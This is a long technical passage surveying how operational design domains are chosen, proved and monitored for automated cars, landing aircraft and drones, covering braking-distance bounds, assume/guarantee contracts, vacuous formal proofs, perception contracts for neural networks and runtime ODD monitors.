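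| Conditions | Speed | Greatest braking | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, level | 60 km/h | 5 m/s² | 40 m |
| Dry, level | 100 km/h | 5 m/s² | 97 m |
| Dry, 6 per cent descent | 100 km/h | 4.4 m/s² | 108 m |
| Icy, level | 60 km/h | 1 m/s² | 165 m |
| Icy, level | 100 km/h | 1 m/s² | 428 m |

If the ODD includes ice and the car can't tell how slippery the road is, its maker has to set $b$ to 1 m/s² everywhere. The theorem still holds, but the car needs 428 clear metres ahead on a dry motorway and would spend much of its time braking for vehicles that pose no danger. Excluding ice makes the proof useful. If the maker leaves $b$ at 5 m/s² and the road turns out to be icy, a car travelling at 60 km/h starts braking 40 metres from an obstacle and hits it at about 50 km/h.

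The same formula links speed to visibility. If fog limits the sensors' range to 50 metres, a stationary obstacle may come into view just after the safety controller has made a decision, so $D(v)$ must be no more than 50 metres. This gives a top speed of about 68 km/h. An ODD could allow 100 km/h in clear air and 68 km/h in fog of a stated density, as long as someone can show that the sensors can detect obstacles 50 metres away in that fog.

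Such a bound is easy to overlook when it enters a model as a constant. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), a study of emergency braking, sets the friction coefficient to 1 and treats the delay in the system's response as negligible. Both simplifications are reasonable for a study of perception, but a developer who reused the result would have to add them to the ODD or repeat the calculation for wet roads and slower brakes. Selvaraj and colleagues leave $b$ as a symbol, which at least forces anyone who uses the theorem to choose a value.

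In other cases, restriction makes a false claim true. At 60 km/h, the car cannot stop for the pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead, but at 30 km/h it can, because it needs only 13 metres. Restricting the car to fenced motorways might also work, if the fence keeps pedestrians out. The proof for the speed limit relies on physics, but it covers only pedestrians who are at least 13 metres away. Fencing removes that condition, but the proof then needs evidence that nobody will climb over the fence or get out of a broken-down car.

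The reason for a restriction also affects what happens when it fails in practice. If the maker excluded motorcycles only to keep the model small, the car might be just as safe behind a motorcycle as behind another vehicle. But a pedestrian on the road could be killed if the maker excluded pedestrians because the safety claim was false with them present.

### Stronger assumptions, weaker contracts

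Adding an assumption makes a contract easier to meet and less useful. Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, show how to check this trade-off by computer when all the assumptions and guarantees are linear inequalities. They consider a car that follows another along a single lane, and two contracts for it:

| | Assumed limit on the leader's acceleration and braking | Guaranteed headway |
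|---|---|---|
| Contract 1 | 9.8 m/s² | 2 s |
| Contract 2 | 9.5 m/s² | 1.9 s |

Contract 1 allows the leader to do more and guarantees a longer headway, so it refines contract 2, meaning that any car that meets contract 1 also meets contract 2. To confirm this, a standard optimisation program searches for the worst case in which contract 2's assumption holds but contract 1's fails, then does the same for the guarantees. If the largest violation is zero or negative, no such case exists. For the assumptions, Sharf and colleagues report −0.03, which matches the 0.3 m/s² difference multiplied by their 0.1-second time step.

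The reverse does not hold. If a leader brakes at 9.7 m/s², contract 1 still guarantees two seconds, but contract 2 guarantees nothing. A maker who proves contract 2 and later wants to widen the domain, by selling the car where vehicles brake harder, needs a new proof.

Sharf and colleagues also use optimisation to show that a particular car meets a contract. The car must keep a two-second headway behind a leader that can brake at up to 9.8 m/s², and it chooses its acceleration from the gap and the two vehicles' speeds. They find that the car always has at least 0.2 metres to spare.

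The result does not depend on the leader's brakes. By the equations, the follower has exactly 0.2 metres to spare after every step, whatever the leader does, so the leader's braking limit of 9.8 m/s² could be ten times higher without changing the result. This is because the model puts no limit on the follower's brakes. For example, a follower travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind a stationary vehicle (a headway of exactly two seconds), would have to brake at 16 m/s² under the formula, about twice what a car can normally achieve on a dry road.

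In Selvaraj and colleagues' model, a car travelling at 30 m/s with $b = 5$ m/s² needs 90 metres to stop, so the model discards this run. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the situation, although its brakes are realistic. Sharf and colleagues' theorem covers it by assuming impossible brakes. They present their model as an illustration of a method, and limiting the follower's braking would make it more realistic. Their example shows that a contract's stated assumption may not be the one the proof depends on. A maker who copied that assumption into an ODD would gain nothing by excluding leaders that brake harder than 9.8 m/s².

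### Empty domains and idle controllers

If the assumptions contradict each other, every run violates at least one of them, so the model excludes them all and the theorem is vacuously true. For example, the ODD in the previous section that required both at most 60 km/h and at least 80 km/h on a motorway would yield a valid safety proof for any controller.

The developer can catch this by also proving that the model has at least one run that ends safely. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) shows that this check is not enough, using two faulty controllers that KeYmaera X proves safe even though their models have plenty of runs.

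The first faulty safety controller checks only that the car will not reach the obstacle within the next interval. It does not check whether the car will then have enough room to stop. Suppose the car is stationary, one metre from an obstacle, and the interval is one second. The nominal controller requests an acceleration of 1.8 m/s², and the safety controller allows it. One second later, the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 m/s. With braking of 3 m/s², it needs 0.54 metres to stop, but it is only 0.1 metres from the obstacle.

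A real car would now hit the obstacle. In the model, however, the environment sets a new critical position at the start of each loop, and the test discards every position that leaves too little room to stop. The proof succeeds because this assumption leaves only the runs in which the obstacle moves out of the way.

To prevent this, the authors require a stronger loop invariant, under which the obstacle can always stay where it is. When they tried such an invariant on the faulty controller, the proof failed, as it should. The model at the start of this section passes the check because its invariant and its test on the environment are the same inequality, so if the gap satisfies the invariant, a stationary obstacle also satisfies the test.

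In the other example, the safety controller has the same fault, but the model also assumes that the nominal controller never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further in one interval than its braking distance. Since the environment always leaves at least that distance, the car can't pass the critical position during the interval, whatever the safety controller does. The theorem is true, but it doesn't show that the safety controller works. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues suggest removing the safety controller from the model and trying the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it didn't depend on the safety controller.

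A developer who keeps adding assumptions until KeYmaera X verifies the theorem may end up with a domain in which even a bad controller is safe. Each assumption excludes more runs, and the runs that obstruct the proof are the ones in which braking is difficult. The car would be safe if it stayed in that domain, but the developer would be wrong to conclude that the controller works.

Probabilities can hide the same problem. *ScenicProver* (2025), which presents a framework for combining evidence about systems with learned components, counts a run as satisfying a contract if the assumption fails or the guarantee holds. This is the standard definition, but the resulting probability can mislead when quoted alone. Suppose a car's assumption fails in 30 per cent of runs, and its guarantee fails in a tenth of the others. The car satisfies its contract in 93 per cent of runs. If it moves to a place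 where the assumption fails in 60 per cent of runs, and the guarantee still fails in a tenth of the others, the figure rises to 96 per cent. Anyone who reports such a probability should also report how often the assumption holds.

A contract can also be too easy to meet because its guarantee is too weak. A car that never moves meets the guarantee of Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, which is one reason they also compared how early their safety controllers intervene. Besides safety, *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) reports a proof that some control strategy brings the vehicle to its target. The proof is for a model of a controller from Autoware, an open-source driving system, and has separate arguments for a vehicle that starts too slow, too fast or within the desired range of speeds. The researchers had to redo an older proof from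 scratch because recent versions of KeYmaera X no longer support some of the commands it used.

### Showing that the assumption holds

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) surveys assumptions in systems that combine software with physical machinery. It distinguishes an *abstract guarantee*, which is about a model, from an *operational guarantee*, which is a falsifiable statement about the real system. The assumptions specify when the abstract guarantee can be trusted to apply to the real system. KeYmaera X can prove only the abstract guarantee.

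Slope and grip data are the easiest of the missing evidence to collect for the car in this section if the ODD names only a few motorways. Test drivers can measure how closely the brakes follow a command, but Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits the delays and disturbances of real vehicles. Adding these to the model would make the invariants harder to find.

The software in the car must also match the model. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) presents a way to derive models automatically from driving software. This could reduce the errors made when writing models by hand, but it has been tested only as a proof of concept. The critical position comes from sensors and perception software, and restricting the domain can reduce their errors but not eliminate them.

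The hardest assumptions to support are about other people. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, a review by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), describes a set of contracts that guarantees traffic without collisions if *all* road users keep to them. No choice of roads or weather can establish that they will. A driver who comes the wrong way down the motorway clearly breaks such an assumption, but the theorem about the safety controller has a less obvious gap. It guarantees only that the car will be stationary when it reaches the critical position, so it still holds if the car brakes to a halt in its lane and the oncoming driver then hits it at 100 km/h.

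## Choosing conditions in which a neural network's perception can be trusted

The braking proof assumes that the critical position is known, but in a real car a neural network may have to estimate it from camera images. Suppose the network overestimates the distance to a stationary lorry by 10 metres. At 100 km/h the safety controller requires a gap of 97 metres, so it may let the car accelerate when the true gap is only 87 metres. In the worst case, the car then hits the lorry at 36 km/h. If the maker knew that the network never overestimates the distance by more than 10 metres, it could solve the problem by adding 10 metres to the required gap.

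No formula gives such a bound. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, point out that nobody can describe mathematically which images a camera might capture of a given situation, so there is no specification to verify the network against. An earlier paper from the same group, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, predicts that fully formal verification of perception models will remain difficult for the foreseeable future. But the network's error depends on conditions such as light and fog. A network with no useful error bound across all conditions may have one in clear daylight, and its maker can restrict the system to operating then.

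### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed the *perception contract*, a stated bound on how far a network's output may differ from the truth. Let $x$ be the true state of the vehicle, $e$ the conditions around it and $o(x,e)$ the output of the perception software. The contract $M$ gives a set $M(x)$ of acceptable outputs for each state, and has to meet two requirements:

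- *Conformance*: $o(x,e) \in M(x)$ for every state and every condition in the domain.
- *Correctness*: the vehicle stays safe even if perception always returns the worst value in $M(x)$.

Any network conforms to a contract that accepts every output, but no useful controller would be safe with such a contract. Accepting only exactly correct outputs would make the controller's task easy, but no real network conforms to a contract that strict.

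The acceptable error varies with the state. In a lane-keeping system that Astorga and colleagues studied, the vehicle can tolerate a larger error in the middle of the lane than at the edge. They started with a controller that is provably safe when perception is perfect, and searched for a contract that preserves the invariant used in that proof. A learning program proposes a contract that covers the network's harmless errors on a set of images. An optimisation program then looks for an error that the contract accepts but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learning program proposes a new contract that excludes that error.

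They used 24,144 simulated images of roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn, and divided the vehicle's positions and headings into 40 regions. In 30 regions every image led to a safe action, and the program found contracts for all 30 in some configurations. In the other ten, some images led to unsafe actions. For instance, when the vehicle was at the edge of the road with the camera facing away from the lane, the network often failed and the controller steered the vehicle off the road. On new simulated drives, the contracts correctly classified 99.9 per cent of the network's estimates as safe or unsafe in the first 30 regions, and 80 to 89 per cent in the other ten.

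### Removing conditions until the aircraft lands safely

Astorga and colleagues fixed the lighting and the roads in advance. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, made the choice of conditions part of the search. Their algorithm starts with a wide range of conditions, including one in which the system is known to work, and repeats the following steps:

1. Sample states and conditions at random, and run the perception software on an image of each.
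2. Fit the contract. One regression predicts the software's typical output in each state, and another finds a radius around it that contains a chosen share of the samples.
3. Calculate a region that contains every path the vehicle could take if perception returned any value in the contract.
4. If the whole region is safe, stop. If at some moment the whole region is unsafe, report a counterexample. Otherwise remove the conditions with large errors, divide the starting positions into smaller groups and try again.

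Li, Yang and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft that lands by camera. The planned approach starts at a height of 120 metres, 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, and descends at 3 degrees. A neural network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to work out the aircraft's position. The perception code was real, but the aircraft and the images were simulated. The researchers varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, where 1.0 is normal, and the angle of the sun to the runway from about −6 to 34 degrees.

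After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a set of conditions in which every calculated path stayed within the safe corridor. The set has an irregular shape:

| Ambient light | Angle of the sun | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 or above 1.15 | Various | Many conditions removed |
| 0.95 to 1.1 | 14° to 23° | Perception poor, because glare hides the key points |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 14° to 23° | Perception reliable, because the sun makes up for the dim light |

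The aircraft stayed in the corridor in all 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, but left it eight times in ten landings under the removed conditions. The domain also depends on where the aircraft starts. The algorithm found a safe domain for starting heights between 118 and 122 metres, but returned a counterexample for a wider set of starting positions, with heights between 100 and 140 metres. All 30 simulated landings from that counterexample failed.

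A second case study involved a drone that flies through a series of gates in fog and poor light. After 23 rounds, only conditions fairly close to clear air and bright light remained. The drone completed all 20 test flights safely in those conditions and failed 19 of 20 outside them.

### What is proved and what is estimated

The proof shows that the aircraft stays in the corridor *if* every output of the perception software lies within the contract. Sampling only estimates how often that happens. Li, Yang and colleagues asked for at least 90 per cent, with a margin of error $\epsilon$ of 1 percentage point and a chance $\delta$ of 0.1 per cent that the estimate is off by more than that. A standard inequality gives the number of samples:

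$$n = \frac{-\ln \delta}{2\epsilon^2} = \frac{6.9}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 34{,}500.$$

They used 40,000, and 92.4 per cent of the outputs lay within the final contract. The theorem requires all of them to lie within it.

The test landings went better, with 98.6 per cent of about 30,000 outputs inside the contract, but an average of about 14 outputs per landing still fell outside it. Unless these were concentrated in a few landings, the theorem did not apply to most of the 30 landings, even though all of them succeeded. The evidence that the real perception software is safe therefore comes largely from those successes. If the true failure rate were 9.5 per cent, 30 successes in a row would still occur one time in twenty. The evidence for the drone is weaker still, because its contract had a target of only 70 per cent.

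The percentage has other weaknesses. The inequality applies only to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to those same samples. The difference may be small with 40,000 samples, and a fresh set would show whether it is. An average can also hide concentrated errors, since a contract with 90 per cent conformance could fail every time in a tenth of the conditions. Li, Yang and colleagues partly address this by reporting conformance separately for small patches of the domain. They also acknowledge that the result holds in real use only if conditions occur with the same frequencies as in the samples.

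The group's next version is explicitly a method for finding ODDs. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, replace the corridor with a requirement that the aircraft converge on its planned path. They use a Lyapunov function $V(x)$, a number that grows with the aircraft's distance from the path and its error in orientation. Outside a small target region, they require

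$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le -0.001 \quad \text{for every perceived value in } M(x).$$

If $V$ always falls at this rate, the aircraft must eventually come within 3.6 metres of the path. A program checks the inequality over a grid of states, and the algorithm removes conditions until the inequality holds. The study used both simulated images and Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow, and it found a domain for each kind of data. The Google Earth images are closer to real ones than those used before, but sampling still establishes conformance only for a chosen percentage of outputs.

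### Starting from the controller

A developer can also work out what the controller needs from perception before looking at any network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an aircraft that taxis along a centre line using TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The paper uses the controller and the aircraft's motion to derive the *weakest assumption* on perception, which permits every sequence of outputs that keeps the aircraft safe.

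In a simplified example, the aircraft is to the left of the centre line, on it or to the right, and one step further out from either side takes it off the runway. The controller steers one step right if the network reports "left", one step left if it reports "right", and otherwise straight ahead. The only dangerous errors are reporting "right" when the aircraft is on the left, and "left" when it is on the right. The weakest assumption excludes only these two errors. Without wind, even a network that always reported "centre" would satisfy it.

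A monitor can sometimes check this assumption without knowing the aircraft's true position. If the aircraft starts on the centre line and the network outputs "left", the controller steers it to the right-hand side. If the next output is also "left", steering right again would take the aircraft off the runway, so the monitor raises an alarm. This check requires a known starting position and an accurate model of the aircraft's motion, and a gust of wind could invalidate both.

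The weakest assumption does not depend on the network, so it remains valid if Boeing retrains TaxiNet, whereas a contract fitted to the old network might not. But the assumption does not specify the light or weather in which TaxiNet satisfies it. Păsăreanu and colleagues' probabilistic model suggests that errors are common in some positions. The model divides the aircraft's sideways position into three bands, coded 0, 1 and 2. When the aircraft is in band 0, the modelled network reports band 1 with a probability of 68 per cent.

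Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, a team that includes Păsăreanu, add the conditions. They found that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. A model built from equal numbers of both would have an accuracy of about 73 per cent, which is wrong for either. They therefore build a separate model for each condition $e$:

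$$\alpha_e(s)(y) = \frac{C_e(s,y)}{\sum_{y'} C_e(s,y')},$$

where $C_e(s,y)$ is the number of images taken in state $s$ for which the network's output was $y$. Combined with the controller and the aircraft's motion, this gives the probability of an error, such as straying too far from the centre line, within a given number of steps.

This method can handle conditions that change during a journey, such as a bright stretch followed by a dark one. It can also bound the probability of an error when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. A manufacturer could use it to allow a short period of darkness in an ODD instead of excluding darkness.

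But the calculation assumes that the network's error at each step depends only on the current state and condition. If a network misreads 10 per cent of images independently, the chance of misreading five in a row is one in 100,000. Glare, however, can affect many images in a row. If all the misreadings came in long runs, the chance of five in a row would be close to one in ten, and the aircraft would have much less opportunity to correct its course.

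### Deriving a domain from recorded conditions

Perception contracts require a model of the controller and images with known true positions. A method from the German Aerospace Center needs only records of operating conditions. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each record as a point in a space with one axis per attribute, such as altitude or speed. Around each recorded point $x_i$ that belongs to the ODD, they place a bell-shaped function

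$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(x_k - x_{ik})^2}{\sigma_{ik}^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the functions into a single score, and a condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold $\zeta$:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr) \ge \zeta.$$

Suppose a new condition is moderately close to several records, each of which gives it a value of 0.6. With two such records, the score is $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. At least six records are needed to pass the threshold of 0.9923 used in one test, and six give a score of 0.996.

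The widths $\sigma_{ik}$ depend on the distance to neighbouring records. Where records are dense, the functions are wide enough to bridge the gaps. An isolated record has a narrow function, so the ODD includes little of the area around it. If the developer also has records of conditions that must stay outside the ODD, the algorithm shrinks the functions that contribute most to their scores until each score is below a second, lower threshold. The developer sets $\zeta$ with held-out records by choosing what share of valid conditions the ODD may wrongly exclude.

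Christensen and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose ODD was already known, so they could check the result. They used 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones, with a million test points for each. More than 99 per cent of the points that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there, compared with 79 per cent of all test points for vertical manoeuvres and 74 per cent for horizontal ones. With the threshold set to exclude 10 per cent of valid conditions, however, the method included only 59 per cent of the points that belonged in the vertical ODD and 46 per cent of those that belonged in the horizontal one.

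These figures are compatible because the 10 per cent applies when conditions occur as often as they do in the records. Half the test points were spread evenly over the whole range, including large parts of the ODD that no recorded flight had visited. For a safety case, it is better to exclude these parts than to accept them without data, but the operator then cannot use conditions that may be safe.

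The method also works for domains with holes. In one experiment, Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical data and checked how often each method wrongly accepted points in it. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the records, accepted 55 per cent of them. Their method accepted 4.2 per cent, or 0.55 per cent when given examples from the excluded region.

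But a domain derived this way shows where data are plentiful, which may differ from where the system is safe, as Christensen and colleagues stress. If an airline lands in dangerous glare every evening, an ODD derived from its records will include that glare. Perception contracts address this by testing how the aircraft behaves in each condition. A developer could combine the two methods by using conditions that passed such a test as the records to include and those that failed as the records to exclude.

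### Tracing the training data to the domain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extends the ODD from road vehicles to any AI-based system and its machine-learned components. A network that finds runways therefore needs its own ODD, and its developer has to show that the data used to build the network match that ODD. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) counts 72 objectives in EASA's guidance on machine learning and notes that DO-178C, the older standard for aviation software, lacks explicit requirements for managing datasets.

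Rabe proposes describing an ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines the vehicle's own motion, the possible positions, speeds and paths of nearby traffic, and the environment, such as a motorway with at least 500 lux of light. The ODD therefore includes the movement of other traffic, which ISO deliberately excludes. A *support function* links each scenario to the images in the dataset that show it.

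With these links, a developer can check whether every scenario has enough images and whether the dataset represents the ODD without bias. The developer still has to record images for any scenario that has none, and can remove any image that matches no scenario, because such an image lies outside the ODD.

Narrowing the domain also greatly reduces the number of images needed. At 100 images per combination, narrowing ten attributes from four values each to two reduces the total from 105 million to 102,400. But even complete coverage shows only that the developer had data for every scenario on the list, and the network may still misread some of them. Rabe's paper is a plan for a doctoral thesis, and the planned tests on established driving datasets have not yet been done.

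### Checking a fitted domain in use

The domain in the landing study would be hard for a pilot to remember, because a sun 14 to 23 degrees from the runway is a problem in normal light but helps in dim light. A program could apply the rule if the aircraft measured the sun's angle and the ambient light. The angle can be calculated from the time, the place and the direction of the runway. Ambient light is more difficult because the simulator's values, such as 0.95, are not in lux, so someone would have to match its scale to a light meter at a real airport.

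The maker could choose a simpler domain inside the fitted one, since an aircraft that is safe throughout a domain is also safe in any part of it. For example, the maker could exclude those sun angles in all light conditions. The rule would be easier to check, but it would also forbid some safe landings.

Developers can also learn the boundary in a readable form from the start. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a method that learns fuzzy rules to identify conditions in which perception is unreliable. Fuzzy rules use graded categories such as "dim" instead of sharp limits. The rules can also run as a monitor alongside the network, and developers can update them when they retrain it. A reviewer can question a readable rule more easily than a product of 600,000 bell-shaped functions, though the rule's quality is limited by the data used to learn it.

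The contract itself is harder to check in use, because it compares the network's output with the truth, which the vehicle does not know. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore reverse the contract. Given an output $y$, they estimate the set of true states that could have produced it,

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\},$$

and have the controller act on the most dangerous of them. If the network reports a gap of 60 metres and the true gap could be anywhere from 45 to 70, the car acts as if it were 45. This could let a maker keep some rain or fog in the ODD and accept more cautious driving there.

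Miao and colleagues tested the method on 45 simulated drives in which a car with camera-based cruise control had violated its safety requirement. The correction made 33 of them safe and increased the average time to complete a drive by only 2.8 per cent. They suggest that the other 12 may have failed because the reversed contract, which they also learned from data, did not always contain the true state.

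Every method in this section depends on the conditions that someone sampled. A combination of ambient light and sun angle that occurs in one in 10,000 conditions would appear about four times in 40,000 samples. If perception failed all four times, the measured conformance would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. More samples would help reveal such rare failures, but not failures caused by conditions that the simulator never varies. The landing domain, for example, limits only ambient light and the angle of the sun. If worn runway markings confuse the network, an aircraft approaching a badly worn runway in good light would still be inside the domain.

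## Keeping the system inside its domain

If a proof assumes a dry road, the car has to check that the road is dry. Shakeri calls this check *ODD monitoring*. If the car is outside its ODD, it has to slow down, hand over control or perform a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a minimal risk condition.

If a monitor checks only present conditions, the car has already left its ODD by the time a check fails. Shakeri also defines a *local operational domain*, the values of the attributes at any chosen place and time, such as a point 500 metres ahead, 20 seconds from now. A monitor can apply the same specification to that point if it has some information about the conditions there.

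### Limits with and without warning

How much warning the car has before it reaches a limit depends on the kind of limit. A map shows where the permitted stretch of motorway ends, and a clock shows how long it is until sunset. The car's software can refuse a route that would break either limit, and can also cap the car's speed, all without interpreting a camera image.

Maps go out of date, though, especially at roadworks. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) compares the lane markings and landmarks the car detects with those on a detailed map. A mismatch could mean that the road has changed or that the car's perception has failed, and either is a reason for caution.

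The system must detect rain, fog and new roadworks, and it needs a suitable sensor for each. Shakeri gives the example of a car that cannot measure smoke. Its maker could leave smoke out of the specification, but a permissive ODD would then include any amount of smoke.

Sensors can't detect what another driver is about to do. A monitor could raise an alarm when the vehicle ahead brakes harder than our restricted car's contract assumes, but by then the gap may already be too short. The maker therefore has to justify the braking assumption in advance.

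### From a sensor reading to an alarm

For a limit that the car can sense, such as a minimum visibility in fog, a monitor has four steps:

1. The sensors record the scene.
2. Software converts the recording into the units of the ODD, for example a visibility of 70 metres.
3. A program compares that value with the limit. This could be a solver such as the one Rafie and colleagues use, which takes the value as given.
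4. If the value is outside the limit, or soon will be, a supervising program chooses a response and the car carries it out.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides the safety argument in a similar way for automated lorries that drive between depots. The developer needs evidence that the lorry classifies each condition correctly, recognises from those conditions when it is leaving its ODD, and then performs the minimal risk manoeuvre.

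A monitor can miss an exit from the ODD, raise a false alarm or respond late. Missed exits are hard to notice because the car may continue to drive normally. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe a car that can still drive outside its ODD but can no longer be relied on to stop safely. Nothing goes wrong until a second fault makes it stop. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* suggests tracking how often lorries in service fail to detect snowfall. The operator would need an independent record of the snow, perhaps from weather stations, since the lorry's own log would not contain the snowfall it missed.

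Reducing false alarms usually increases the delay. Suppose a monitor checks for fog twice a second, and 1 per cent of the checks in clear air give a false alarm. That makes 72 false alarms an hour. If the errors are independent and the car reacts only to three alarms in a row, the rate falls to about one every 140 hours. But the two extra checks take a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres. The monitor is also more likely to miss real fog. If each check has a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, the chance that three in a row all detect it is only 73 per cent. And if low sun causes false alarms for several seconds at a time, waiting for three in a row prevents far fewer of them.

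A system can also leave and re-enter its ODD repeatedly when a condition hovers around a limit. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a car whose ODD requires a network delay of at most 250 milliseconds, on a connection whose delay is close to that. The car could switch in and out of its ODD many times a minute. A stricter limit for re-entry, such as 200 milliseconds, would prevent most of the switching.

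### What researchers have measured

Recent studies measure performance on parts of this task or on similar tasks, so none of the figures below is an error rate for a complete ODD monitor.

In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested the second step, turning images into ODD attributes. They used vision-language models, which process images and text together, and did not train them for the task. Their own dataset has 2,320 images of 232 concepts, including road markings, weather and scenery. The best prompts gave the model definitions, divided the concepts among five specialist roles and asked for intermediate reasoning.

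Each image in that dataset is labeled only with its main concept, so the test measures how often a model names that concept but can't count false alarms. A model that listed all 232 concepts for every image would get a perfect score. The images also show their concepts clearly and mostly by day, whereas an ODD exit often starts with something ambiguous, such as the first thin fog.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that finds runways for landing aircraft. It distinguishes three kinds of monitor. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks operating conditions against rules, an out-of-distribution monitor looks for images unlike the training data, and an out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the network is making a mistake. The paper evaluates monitors by both the dangerous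 images they accept and the safe ones they reject, because a monitor that rejected every image would be safe but useless.

The operational design domain (ODD) requires clear daylight without fog or rain. But the dataset has no record of the weather, so the ODD monitor checks only the aircraft's position and orientation. When the researchers added artificial fog to the test images, this monitor could not detect it, and only the other two monitors had a chance of doing so. The ODD also excluded many of the images meant for training. The position and orientation check alone left only 7,868 of 12,212, or 64 per cent.

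An ODD monitor can also miss conditions that the ODD includes but the developers covered poorly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a developer's model of the ODD is only an approximation, so some parts of the domain lack adequate coverage. A monitor that compares the weather with the specification would detect no problem in those parts.

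*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) reports both missed detections and false alarms, though for unusual scenes rather than ODD exits. A vision-language model is given a video that stops before the outcome and predicts what the car should do. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the car did. On 235 generated clips, it detected 77.3 per cent of the inappropriate actions and raised a false alarm on 12 per cent of the appropriate ones. A simpler monitor that assessed the video in one step detected only 53.6 per cent, but had a lower false alarm rate of 7.2 per cent.

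Nearly half of those clips showed an inappropriate action, but such actions should be much rarer on a real road. If they occurred in one scene in 1,000 and the error rates stayed the same, there would be about 155 false alarms for every correct one, and a car that stopped at each of them would make little progress.

*Observe Before You Alert* (2026) tested how early a monitor could warn of a collision. The monitor raised an alert in 88.9 per cent of 2,211 simulated collisions filmed from the roadside, on average 7.31 seconds in advance, which would be enough time to stop from 100 km/h. However, every clip ended in a collision, so a monitor that was always on alert would have scored 100 per cent.

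### Estimating confidence from the causes of a hazard

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose a monitor that outputs a degree of confidence instead of a plain "inside" or "outside". They apply it to a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian while moving.

One method starts from the hazard and works backwards. A *fault tree* breaks a collision down into the events that could cause it, such as a pedestrian being present, the detector failing to see them and the car braking too late. Conditions that affect these events, including fog, the angle of the sun and wet ground, become attributes of the operational design domain (ODD), and each attribute gets numerical limits. For example, the thickest of five fog classes covers visibility below 60 metres.

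The fault tree then becomes a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of events with a table that gives each event's probability for every combination of its causes. Suppose, for illustration, that a pedestrian is present 10 per cent of the time, and the detector misses a pedestrian 2 per cent of the time in clear air and 30 per cent in thick fog. The chance that a pedestrian is present and unseen is then 0.2 per cent in clear air and 3 per cent in fog. As the car drives, the network recalculates the probabilities using sensor data on the weather, the type of road and the car's speed. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also include how well the training data covered the conditions and how uncertain the detector is.

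Experts supply the first probabilities, and simulations can refine both these and the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). The refined limits need checking, as two examples from the printed rules for the parking car show. At 60 km/h without rain, one rule puts the car inside its ODD and another puts it outside when the light and visibility fit both rules. In heavy rain at the same speed, one rule allows visibility below about 2.6 kilometres, while another excludes better visibility. A solver could find the contradiction in the first example, but only somebody who knows that fog is dangerous would notice that the limits in the second are the wrong way round.

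Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator, by changing the weather during a drive and displaying the confidence value. They give no figures for missed exits from the domain, false alarms or detection delays, so it is unknown whether the confidence would fall early enough for the car to stop.

### Why the boundary needs a margin

"Early enough" can be calculated for fog. With a visibility of 60 metres and braking of 5 m/s², and ignoring reaction time, the car can stop for a stationary obstacle only if

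$$v \le \sqrt{2 \times 5 \times 60} = 24.5 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 88 km/h. At 100 km/h it needs 77 metres. If the monitor raises its alarm when visibility falls to 60 metres, a car at that speed could hit an obstacle at about 47 km/h, even if the monitor made no mistake and the brakes engaged at once.

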